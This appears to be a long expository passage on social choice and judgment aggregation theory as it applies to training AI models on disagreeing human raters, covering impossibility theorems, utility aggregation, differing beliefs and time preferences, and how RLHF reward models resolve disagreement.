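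Arrow's theorem follows from the same result, at least for rankings without ties. The derivation turns each ranking into judgments such as "A is preferable to B" and treats transitivity as a law of logic. A Condorcet cycle then becomes a contradiction among majority judgments. Independence becomes Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the requirement to respect unanimous judgments becomes the Pareto condition. Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed that these preference judgments have the two properties that force dictatorship. Mongin points out that proving the full theorem, which allows ties, takes a more roundabout argument.

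Nagai and Ono (2026) extended these results in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*. They asked whether the problem would disappear if people judged only what must or may be true, and never what is true. They found that some sets of such judgments, all built from a single underlying claim, still force dictatorship if the rule treats accepting and rejecting a claim symmetrically.

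### Estimates instead of yes or no

A developer who asks for numbers instead, such as how harmful an answer would be on a scale from 0 to 100, faces the same problem, as Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All three agree that GDP is the product of the other two figures.

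| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's estimate of total output equals their estimate of output per worker times their estimate of the number of workers, but this doesn't hold for the group's medians or averages. The median output per worker times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion euros, while the median total output is 2,900 billion. The product of the averages is 3,090 billion, while the average total output is 3,016 billion. The same thing could happen if raters estimated how likely an answer is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, and the expected harm, which is the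 product of the two.

Dietrich and List prove that no rule for such problems can meet six conditions at once:

- Universality: the rule accepts every profile of consistent judgments.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments respect the constraints between the issues.
- Anonymity: the rule treats all the people alike.
- Pairwise neutrality: if the group splits between two sets of judgments and one side would win, that side would also win if the two sides exchanged views.
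- Issuewise independence: the group's judgment on an issue depends only on people's judgments on that issue.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if someone changes her judgments to match the group's, the group's judgments don't change.

The theorem applies whenever three or more judgments can be inconsistent together even though any smaller subset of them is consistent. Taking the median violates only collective rationality, while averaging also violates reinforcement monotonicity. For example, if half the group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but if someone who said 10 switches to 15, the average rises even though that person has moved to the group's answer.

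Dietrich and List find the first four conditions hard to give up and the last two more open to dispute, since it isn't obvious why the estimate of GDP should ignore what people think about output and employment. They defend the last two on the grounds that they protect the group from strategic misreporting. A rater who thinks the others underestimate a harm can pull an average towards her own view by exaggerating, but she can't do this to a median, because the median depends on which side of it her estimate falls and not on how far away it is. Dietrich and List prove that any rule that accepts every profile and leaves no room for such manipulation must satisfy both conditions, so no rule can satisfy the first four and also be safe from manipulation.

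Raters who could manipulate the result have a reason to do so only if they know roughly what others will say and care more about the outcome than about answering truthfully. A campaign group that has organised its members to take part in a public consultation may well meet both conditions, while a paid rater working through hundreds of comparisons may meet neither.

### Does the contradiction fade in a large crowd?

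In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that around 800 people at an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Condorcet had given a mathematical reason to expect such results more than a century earlier. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

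Dietrich and List extend this to estimates and to many connected issues. They call someone competent on an issue if, whatever the truth is, her chances of overestimating it and of underestimating it are each below one half. If people are independent, equally reliable, and competent on every issue, their median estimate approaches the truth on every issue as the group grows. Since the truth is consistent, the chance that the group's judgments contradict one another shrinks towards zero.

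The phrase "on every issue" matters because raters can be right more often than not about each premise and still usually get the conclusion wrong. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each rater has a 60 per cent chance of recognising each as true, with independent errors. Out of a thousand raters, about 600 will accept P and about 600 will accept Q, but only about 360 will accept both and conclude that the assistant should withhold its answer. The other 640 or so will reject that conclusion. Adding raters makes this contradiction more certain unless each rater has a better than 71 per cent chance of being right about each premise, which would make her more likely than not to get both right.

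Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions "very unrealistic". People talk to one another and rely on the same evidence, so their mistakes aren't independent, and misleading evidence can make most of them wrong at once. A second theorem therefore assumes only that people tend to be competent, meaning that situations in which they do well are at least as likely as situations in which they do equally badly. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but their reliability usually stays below a limit short of certainty. The median then no longer guarantees consistency, even in very large groups.

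Both theorems also assume that there is an independent fact for people to get right or wrong. This is plausible for P, because whether survival figures would leave the woman badly depressed is a fact about her, although people may disagree about how bad counts as serious. A developer could consult research on how patients react to such news, and might do better to combine that evidence than to count votes. The philosopher Jon Williamson has made a similar proposal for judgment aggregation in general.

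Q, by contrast, asks whether sparing her the harm matters more than telling her what she wants to know. Some philosophers hold that such questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, while others deny it. If there is no such answer, nobody can be more likely than not to find it, and the jury theorems don't apply.

Public disagreement doesn't rule out a moral fact, because competent people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that adding independent, competent advisers makes the majority more reliable but disagreement more frequent. If each adviser is right 60 per cent of the time, three are unanimous 28 per cent of the time and five only about 9 per cent.

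But even someone who believes in moral facts needs a reason to think most people judge them competently. Nobody can check Q by measurement, as Galton could check the ox's weight with a scale. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), which combines moral judgments from several language models, compares the results with human judgments "in the absence of the objective ground truth". This comparison measures agreement with people, who may be wrong. Their moral mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because people who grow up in the same society learn many of the same prejudices. The truth-tracking argument therefore gives a developer some reason to trust a large crowd on P, but much less reason to trust it on Q.

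Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn those who trust the crowd not to confuse a rule for combining opinions, which is part of a procedure for making decisions, with the standard that makes a decision right. They think a developer should choose whichever rule best serves the standard it cares about, given the information and resources it can obtain.

### Bringing opinions together, or choosing whose count

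If majority judgments can't be relied on to be consistent with one another, a developer has to give something up, and one option is universal domain. Majority voting gives consistent results whenever people's judgments are unidimensionally aligned, meaning that one can line people up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the group's judgments match hers and are consistent because hers are. A similar condition makes the median safe for numerical estimates.

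Ana, Ben and Chloe can't form such a line. Chloe is the only one who rejects P, Ben is the only one who rejects Q, and Ana is the only one who wants to withhold the answer. Each of them would therefore have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends.

Discussion might change that, but it wouldn't favour any particular outcome. If Ben persuades Chloe that the figures would do serious harm, she joins Ana, and the assistant withholds them. If he instead persuades Ana that adults are entitled to such information, nobody wants to withhold it, and the assistant answers. List and Pettit note doubts that discussion brings people closer at all, since it sometimes drives groups towards extremes. A developer surveying people who never meet can't rely on discussion.

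Giving up anonymity also works. If one person's judgments decide everything, the assistant is as consistent as that person. It withholds the figures if Ana decides and gives them if Ben or Chloe does, though Ben and Chloe have opposite reasons. List and Pettit describe a milder arrangement, in which an authority steps in only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal. They compare the authority to a company's directors. OpenAI's internal reviewers had a similar role in its survey, but there was no appeal.

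Giving some people extra weight without letting anyone rule doesn't remove the contradiction, though it may be fairer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for instance, suggest that judgments of harmfulness may call for methods that give priority to the worse off, so a developer might count seriously ill people's views for more. But List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reports a proof by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees that if one drops anonymity and keeps the rest of List and Pettit's conditions, only dictatorships remain.

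### Deciding some questions before others

Courts often vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which gives up systematicity. In the case of the three raters, majorities accept P and Q, so the assistant withholds the figures, although two of the raters think it should give them. With two premises and an odd number of people who all vote, the two majorities must share at least one person, so somebody always supports the result. With three premises, as in the workplace case, there may be no such person. Mongin's third version of the canonical theorem builds on this problem. If the premises are closely enough connected, any rule that decides each premise separately and respects unanimity on every proposition makes one person a dictator over the premises.

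Voting only on the conclusion would give the woman her figures but leave the assistant with no view about P or Q. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, don't think judges should always prefer one method. They propose that when the paradox arises, the judges should discuss and vote on which method to use, considering, for example, whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more. This makes the choice explicit. But judges who already know what each method would produce can vote for the one that gives the verdict they want, and here Ben and Chloe would outvote Ana.

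Voters can also manipulate premise voting by misreporting their judgments. Ben wants the woman to have her figures, and he can get that by claiming that they wouldn't do serious harm. Only Ana then accepts P, so the group rejects P and therefore the conclusion.

People may not even agree about which propositions are the premises. Someone could be more confident that the assistant should answer the woman than they are about either P or Q, and work backwards to what must be wrong with the reasons for withholding. A more general method allows for this. The group takes the questions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each, unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, which it then adopts.

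| Order of questions | What the group holds | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, withhold? | The harm is serious, and preventing it outranks her wish | Withholds the figures |
| P, withhold?, Q | The harm is serious, but preventing it doesn't outrank her wish | Gives the figures |
| Q, withhold?, P | Preventing serious harm would outrank her wish, but the harm isn't serious | Gives the figures |

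Each position is consistent and is held by one of the three raters. The answer to the last question always contradicts the majority view on that question, so whoever sets the order chooses which majority loses. List observes that this path dependence can be a virtue if some propositions deserve priority, as a constitution does over ordinary laws. It is harder to defend if the order depends only on when somebody happened to ask each question.

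Such contradictions are common in groups that decide things over time. List and Pettit imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they must decide whether to cut other spending, and the earlier votes may commit them to cuts that most of them oppose. A developer that consults the public every few months would face the same problem and have to either overrule the latest vote or reopen the old ones.

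New information raises a related problem. When a new study of patients' reactions appears, a developer could let the raters revise their judgments and then combine them, or combine the old judgments and let the assistant revise the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Dietrich and List (2024), including another impossibility theorem, on when these two procedures agree. Where they disagree, an assistant that updates sensibly on its own may reach different views from those its raters would now produce together.

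### Requiring more than a majority

A group can also keep its judgments consistent by making fewer of them. According to List and Pettit, a group that votes on k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, will never contradict itself if it accepts only what more than (k−1)/k of its members support. For the assistant's three questions, the threshold is two thirds.

List gives a sharper version, in which k is the number of propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent set. A list of a hundred principles would need a threshold of only two thirds if no conflict among them required more than three propositions. If more than two thirds of the group accept each of three propositions, fewer than a third reject each, so at least one person must accept all three. Since that person is consistent, the three propositions are too. In the workplace case, where three premises conflict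 with rejecting the sacrifice, the threshold rises to three quarters. With ten premises it is ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent, which is why 90 per cent support for each wasn't enough.

P, Q and "don't withhold" each have exactly two thirds of the votes, but a position needs more than two thirds, so the group takes no position on any of them. List and Pettit say that a group that can act only on broad agreement would mostly be "in a state of suspended animation". An assistant can't suspend action in this way, because if it doesn't reply to the woman's question, it has withheld the answer, the outcome only Ana wanted. Someone therefore has to choose its default behavior, which can't be determined from the survey votes.

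Larger groups can also end up with gaps in their reasoning. If seven out of nine raters accept P and seven accept Q, but only five accept both, the group accepts each premise and takes no position on withholding the figures. The developer can add whatever follows from the accepted propositions without creating an inconsistency. But the group then accepts a conclusion that lacks the support it requires for everything else, so the rule no longer satisfies systematicity. List reports that, for a large class of questions and under the other usual conditions, every rule that satisfies both independence and deductive closure is an oligarchy, as in Gibbard's result about rankings.

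### The nearest consistent position

Computer scientists who combine conflicting databases use another method, which gives no question priority. They pick the consistent position with the smallest total distance from everyone's judgments. The simplest measure, the Hamming distance, counts the questions on which two sets of judgments differ. When the majority judgments are already consistent, the result matches them. The method gives up independence, since people's judgments on one question can affect the group's verdict on another, and this leaves it open to manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can also take a great deal of computation when there are many questions.

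Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's positions tie on total Hamming distance. Ben's position differs from Ana's on Q and on withholding, and from Chloe's on P and Q, so its total is four. Ana's and Chloe's totals are also four. The only other consistent position is to reject both premises and give the woman her figures, and its total is five. A developer would need a further rule to break the tie, and that rule would decide what the assistant does.

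The economists Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. Ana and Ben disagree about withholding the figures only because they disagree about Q, so it seems wrong to count both disagreements. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the fewest logically coherent changes that would turn one position into the other. Ben's position is one change away from Ana's, because changing his mind about Q also changes his verdict on withholding. His position is two changes away from Chloe's.

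| Position | Total Hamming distance | Total coherent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's: P, Q, withhold | 4 | 2 |
| Ben's: P, not Q, answer | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe's: not P, Q, answer | 4 | 3 |
| Neither P nor Q, answer | 5 | 4 |

With this measure, Ana's position wins outright and the assistant withholds the figures, as it does when the raters vote only on the premises. The tie disappears because the new measure doesn't count the conclusion as a separate disagreement. Ben and Chloe could reasonably object that the one question they agree on is whether the woman gets an answer.

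## Adding up utilities when people also disagree about facts and timing

Rankings and yes-or-no judgments leave out how much each person cares. Ana may only slightly prefer a blunt verdict on the novelist's manuscript to a gentle one, while Ben finds the blunt verdict cruel. A majority vote counts their opinions equally. A developer who could measure the strength of people's preferences could add up the numbers, and ranking options by their totals can't produce a cycle. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi went further, arguing that any group that is coherent about risk and respects unanimous preferences must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

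### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi measured strength of preference by people's choices between lotteries, options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Ana likes the blunt verdict (A) best and the refusal to judge (C) least, so the developer gives them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between getting the gentle verdict (B) for certain and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.9. If her preferences between lotteries satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These conditions include completeness, transitivity and independence, which means that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. The zero and the unit of her scale are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer.

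Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences between lotteries obey it too.
- If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers p, the group strictly prefers p.

The group therefore ranks lotteries by the average value of U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight wᵢ is positive.

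We can see why by listing the average utilities each lottery gives Ana, Ben and Chloe. If two lotteries have the same list, all three people are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's average utility is halfway between their average utilities for the two. The same is true of the group's utility, because the group also obeys expected utility theory. A function that behaves this way for every such mixture can't curve, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later authors gave sound proofs.

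The theorem applies to the three people whose majority preferences formed a Condorcet cycle. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

| | A (blunt) | B (gentle) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Sum with Chloe's numbers multiplied by ten | 4 | 1.9 | 10.2 |

With equal weights, the group ranks the replies B, A, C, and the cycle is gone. Ana and Chloe both prefer A to B, but B has the higher total because they lose only 0.4 between them when the assistant gives B, the gentle verdict, instead of A, while Ben gains 1. An assistant that followed these totals would never pay for a series of swaps that brought it back to the reply it started with.

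In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption on grounds of fairness. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the same kidney, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. Expected utility theory then requires the group to be indifferent between giving the kidney to Ana and tossing a coin for it, even though the coin toss seems fairer.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

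Multiplying Chloe's numbers by ten doesn't change any choice she would make, because the unit of her scale was arbitrary. But it reverses the order of A and B in the group's ranking and moves C from last place to first. A factor of 1.8 is enough for C to win. The theorem shows that some set of weights represents the group's preferences, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be. To choose them, the developer has to judge whether the difference between C and B matters more to Chloe than the difference between B and A matters to Ben.

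One solution is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as in the table. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) mentions a theorem by Florian Brandl that leads to a sum of utilities rescaled like this. But rescaling, like the Borda count, makes the result depend on which options are on the list. If the developer drops C and rescales, Ana and Chloe each give A a 1 and B a 0, while Ben does the opposite, so A now beats B by two to one. Rescaling also treats someone who barely cares which reply is chosen as if the choice mattered as much to her as to anyone else.

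Many economists reject any comparison of utility between people. Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, drawing on the idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive, which could serve as a common unit. People also make these comparisons in everyday life, as when they judge that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. These arguments work best when the utilities describe people's own lives, so they help a developer less with Chloe, whose objection to machines judging art has little to do with her own happiness.

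Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different problem, which arises within each person's scale. Utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and Weymark argued that Harsanyi hadn't justified this view because he hadn't shown that his utilities measure well-being. Ana's 0.9 for the gentle verdict (B) is based on which gambles she would accept. She may rate B highly because it is nearly as good for her as the blunt verdict (A), or because she dislikes risk. If her well-being under B is only a quarter of the way from its level under C to its level under A, B's total falls to 1.25 and A has the highest total.

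Greaves replies that the objection assumes an exact scale of well-being that nobody had before decision theory. Similarly, a request for a cube "twice as big" could mean twice the width, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague word precise, and his critics have no rival measurement to show that he chose wrongly. But Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, since it gives no way to compare one person's well-being with another's.

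A developer can add up well-being on a scale other than Harsanyi's and still get an order without cycles. But if that scale isn't just a stretched or shifted version of Harsanyi's, an assistant that maximises the average total will, in some cases, reject a gamble that everyone wants it to take.

### When people agree for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. But people asked how an assistant should behave also disagree about what a given behavior would lead to.

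The obvious remedy is to combine people's beliefs into a group belief and their utilities into a group utility, then maximise the group's expected utility. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser required the group to adopt any belief that everyone shares, and never to choose an option when everyone expects to be better off with another. They proved that only dictatorial ways of combining beliefs meet these requirements. In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved related results in Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, which derives people's probabilities and utilities from their preferences.

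*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the conflict with a duel. Two gentlemen each assign a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. The duel is therefore worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, so both prefer to fight.

But whoever wins, the two utilities add up to −4, so a group that weighs the men equally will prefer no duel whatever it believes about their chances. It would endorse the duel only if it gave one man's utility more than five times the weight of the other's and was confident that he would win. To respect the men's unanimous preference, the group would thus have to move towards one man's point of view.

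In a 1997 article, Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", where people agree on what to do only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a group has no reason to respect such agreement. They require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members also agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs.

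The same thing could easily happen in a survey about an assistant. Suppose two people both want it to tell a seriously ill woman her survival figures. One thinks the figures will calm her and wants her to be calm. The other thinks they will frighten her into accepting treatment and wants her to accept it. They give the same answer, but at least one of them is wrong about the effect, and their rankings alone wouldn't reveal this.

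People may agree about the probabilities for incompatible reasons. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines citizens who all believe that leaving the European Union would harm Britain's economy. Some think the government's advisers said so and were telling the truth, while others think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues' condition doesn't exclude this kind of agreement.

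A group could also try to respect everyone by leaving some comparisons open. It might prefer one option to another only if the first is better according to every probability it considers plausible. Earlier work showed that this approach can give everyone some weight if people's ranges of plausible probabilities overlap. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) allows for degrees of plausibility and finds that overlap is no longer enough. Unless everyone shares at least one most plausible set of probabilities, a group that follows every unanimous preference must give somebody no weight, even if their opinions differ only slightly.

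### Beliefs that stay coherent as evidence arrives

A group that averages its members' beliefs can contradict itself when it learns something. Dietrich shows this with another version of the duel, in which the second man doesn't mind dying and so assigns a utility of 0 to losing. The group's average utility is then 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The second man will win if he is stronger or better armed.

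| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's belief | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Both men then learn that the second man has no better weapon. If the group updates its average belief, it gives the first man an 83 per cent chance of winning and favours the duel, which is now worth 0.08. If the two men update their own beliefs first and the group then averages them, the first man's chance is 72 per cent, the duel is worth −0.19, and the group opposes it. As with yes-or-no judgments, the group's decision can depend on whether opinions are revised before or after they are combined.

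Dietrich avoids this by combining beliefs geometrically. For two people with equal weight, this means multiplying their probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Both procedures then give the first man about an 80 per cent chance. Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three possibilities, combining beliefs this way and taking a weighted sum of utilities is the only method that keeps the group coherent over time and meets two modest conditions. The group's preferences must change smoothly with people's preferences, and when people share all their beliefs and are all indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too.

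Geometric pooling is probably the best case for a coherent group agent, but it can change a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose two people both think there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, but one gives snow 40 per cent and sunshine 10 per cent, while the other reverses those figures. Pooling their beliefs this way gives rain a probability of about 56 per cent.

### An agent that shifts its weights

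In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) accept unanimous preferences even when they rest on conflicting beliefs, and ask what kind of agent would satisfy them. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each assigns a utility of 30 to the whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

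If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. But if it promises to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. A robot with fixed weights can't provide it. It always splits the cake unless one person has more than two thirds of the weight, in which case that person always gets all of it.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that a robot's policy is Pareto-optimal only if the robot judges how well an action serves each person using that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has since observed.

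Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If her next prediction beats Bob's by the same factor, her weight rises to almost 0.99, but if Bob's beats hers by that factor, the weights return to 0.5 each.

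Whether this robot has stable values depends on what we count as its values. Critch and Russell show that it acts as if someone had tossed a coin at the start and hidden the result. If the coin landed heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot should maximise her utility, and if it landed tails, the same holds for Bob. As the robot learns more, it becomes surer how the coin landed, but its overall objective never changes, so its plan contains no predictable reversals.

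The combined agent's goals do change over time, though, for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. When a person learns that a cake is red, she may change her mind about how to be fair to Bob, but she has no reason to care less about him. An assistant built this way from a public survey would gradually stop serving people who forecast badly, even if their moral views were as good as anyone's. They would also have reason to withdraw their support, as Bob does once he has seen the cake.

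Whoever gets the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake would have produced 40. Alice and Bob can both expect 27 only because their beliefs conflict, just as the duellists can both expect to win. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, observe that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. They would count one option as better for everyone only if everyone would prefer it under some shared set of beliefs. No shared belief about the cake's colour could make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet to an equal split.

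Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, suggests applying one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own, to everyone's utilities. This makes sense if the agent is better informed than the people it serves, and it lets Harsanyi's theorem apply again. But the agent would sometimes refuse to do what everyone asks for.

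### When people discount the future differently

Even people who agree about all the facts may differ in how much they care about the future. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a benefit a year from now counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit today. Someone who always uses the same factor makes consistent plans, but two people with different factors may not be able to make a consistent plan together.

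Suppose an assistant manages savings for Ana, whose discount factor is 0.9, and Ben, whose factor is 0.3. It can give each of them 10 units of utility after one year or 15 units after two years, and it maximises the sum of their discounted utilities.

| | Deciding today: 10 in one year | Deciding today: 15 in two years | Deciding a year later: 10 at once | Deciding a year later: 15 in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
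| Ana | 9 | 12.15 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Ben | 3 | 1.35 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 12 | 13.5 | 20 | 18 |

Today the assistant plans to wait for the 15 units, but a year later it takes the 10. Neither person has changed their mind, since Ana always prefers to wait and Ben never does. Ben cares so little about distant benefits that Ana's preference decides the plan, but his preference counts for more as the payment approaches. A bank could charge the assistant a fee to lock the money away and another to release it.

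The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that if people's time preferences differ at all, every Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time. They point out in *Collective Time Preferences* that this is true even if everyone gets the same utility from consumption at any given moment. In laboratory experiments they summarise in an earlier version of the 2015 paper, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of others gave extra weight to the present, and fewer than two per cent were consistent over time.

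Pitis examines what this means for reinforcement learning, where an agent's reward usually depends only on its current situation and action. In his example, an agent values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing twice first is worth 3.18. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. If it repeats this calculation every morning, it never works, and playing forever is worth only 1.00.

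Pitis proves that no reward of the usual kind can avoid such reversals for every combination of people while following expected utility theory, counting everyone and respecting unanimous indifference. Suppose one person is indifferent between two plans and another isn't. Only the second person's preference can then affect the group's choice, so the group has to discount the future as she does. With a different pair of plans, the group has to discount as the first person does, and it can't do both if their discount factors differ.

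To stay consistent, the agent has to take the past into account. Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work now scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for another day first scores about 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The same method would make Ana and Ben's assistant wait for the 15 units.

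Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, find that an agent serving several people may need to remember how much time has passed. In their example, two hotel owners each earn $3 million a year. They could each spend $1 million on an expansion and earn $6 million a year from then on. One owner's discount factor is two thirds and the other's is one third. The best plan is to wait two years and then expand, which gives a combined discounted value of $14.11 million. An agent that started afresh every year would always decide to wait two more years, so it would never expand and the combined value would be $13.5 million. Bahmani and colleagues show that an agent can follow the best plan by counting the years, and that a computer can usually find such a plan efficiently.

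Consistency of this kind favours the most patient people. Because Ana's weight shrinks more slowly than Ben's, it is three times his after one year and 243 times his after five. *Collective intertemporal choice*, by Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal, distinguishes time consistency, which requires today's best plan to remain the best later, from time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same when all dates shift equally. The preferences of one person with a constant discount factor satisfy both. A group like Ana and Ben can have consistency only by giving up invariance, so an assistant that started serving them today would choose differently from one that had served them for five years, even if both had the same options.

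The weights chosen at the start would also govern every later decision, even if people's preferences changed. Pitis objects that a generation "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors" and proposes letting the original weights fade as newer ones come in. In one of his examples, an agent comes to value occasional play, and a plan that replaces a tenth of the old weighting at each step is still worth 3.105 by the original standard, out of a maximum of 3.2. An agent whose weights fade is no longer perfectly consistent, and someone has to decide how quickly they should fade.

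## What a reward model does with people who disagree

Developers rarely have the numbers they would need to add up people's utilities, so in RLHF they collect people's choices between answers and fit a reward model that scores each answer. Pan, Yu and colleagues report in *FGD-Align* that annotators disagreed on about 39 per cent of the examples in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons, and about 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, a set of 12,000. Fitting the reward model settles these disagreements by giving each answer a single score.

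### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that someone picks A over B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). This chance depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by 1 and 88 per cent when A leads by 2.

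The developer trains the assistant to maximise the average of these scores minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.3 higher. If τ is 1, the trained assistant gives the higher-scoring answer 57 per cent of the time. If τ is 0.1, it does so 95 per cent of the time, so with a weak penalty a small difference in score makes one answer nearly certain.

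Scores are numbers, so they can't form a cycle even when people's preferences do. When Ana, Ben and Chloe compared the three replies to the novelist, the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each by two votes to one. To match these votes, each reply would have to score 0.69 higher than the one it beat, for a total of 2.08 around the cycle. But the differences between scores around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three replies the same score.

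In practice, training rarely produces an exact tie. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated choices between colours, with preferences that formed the same kind of cycle (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, 2025). After RLHF, the model named green every time. Nothing in the preferences favoured green, and another run could have settled on red or blue.

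### Which ranking training produces

Even when people's preferences don't form a cycle, the scores may not match what most people want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which here amounts to the share of people who prefer an answer to a rival, averaged over its rivals.

If we ignore a small penalty on large scores, the best-fitting scores predict exactly as many wins for each answer as the annotators recorded. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it also has more predicted wins. Ranking the answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by recorded wins.

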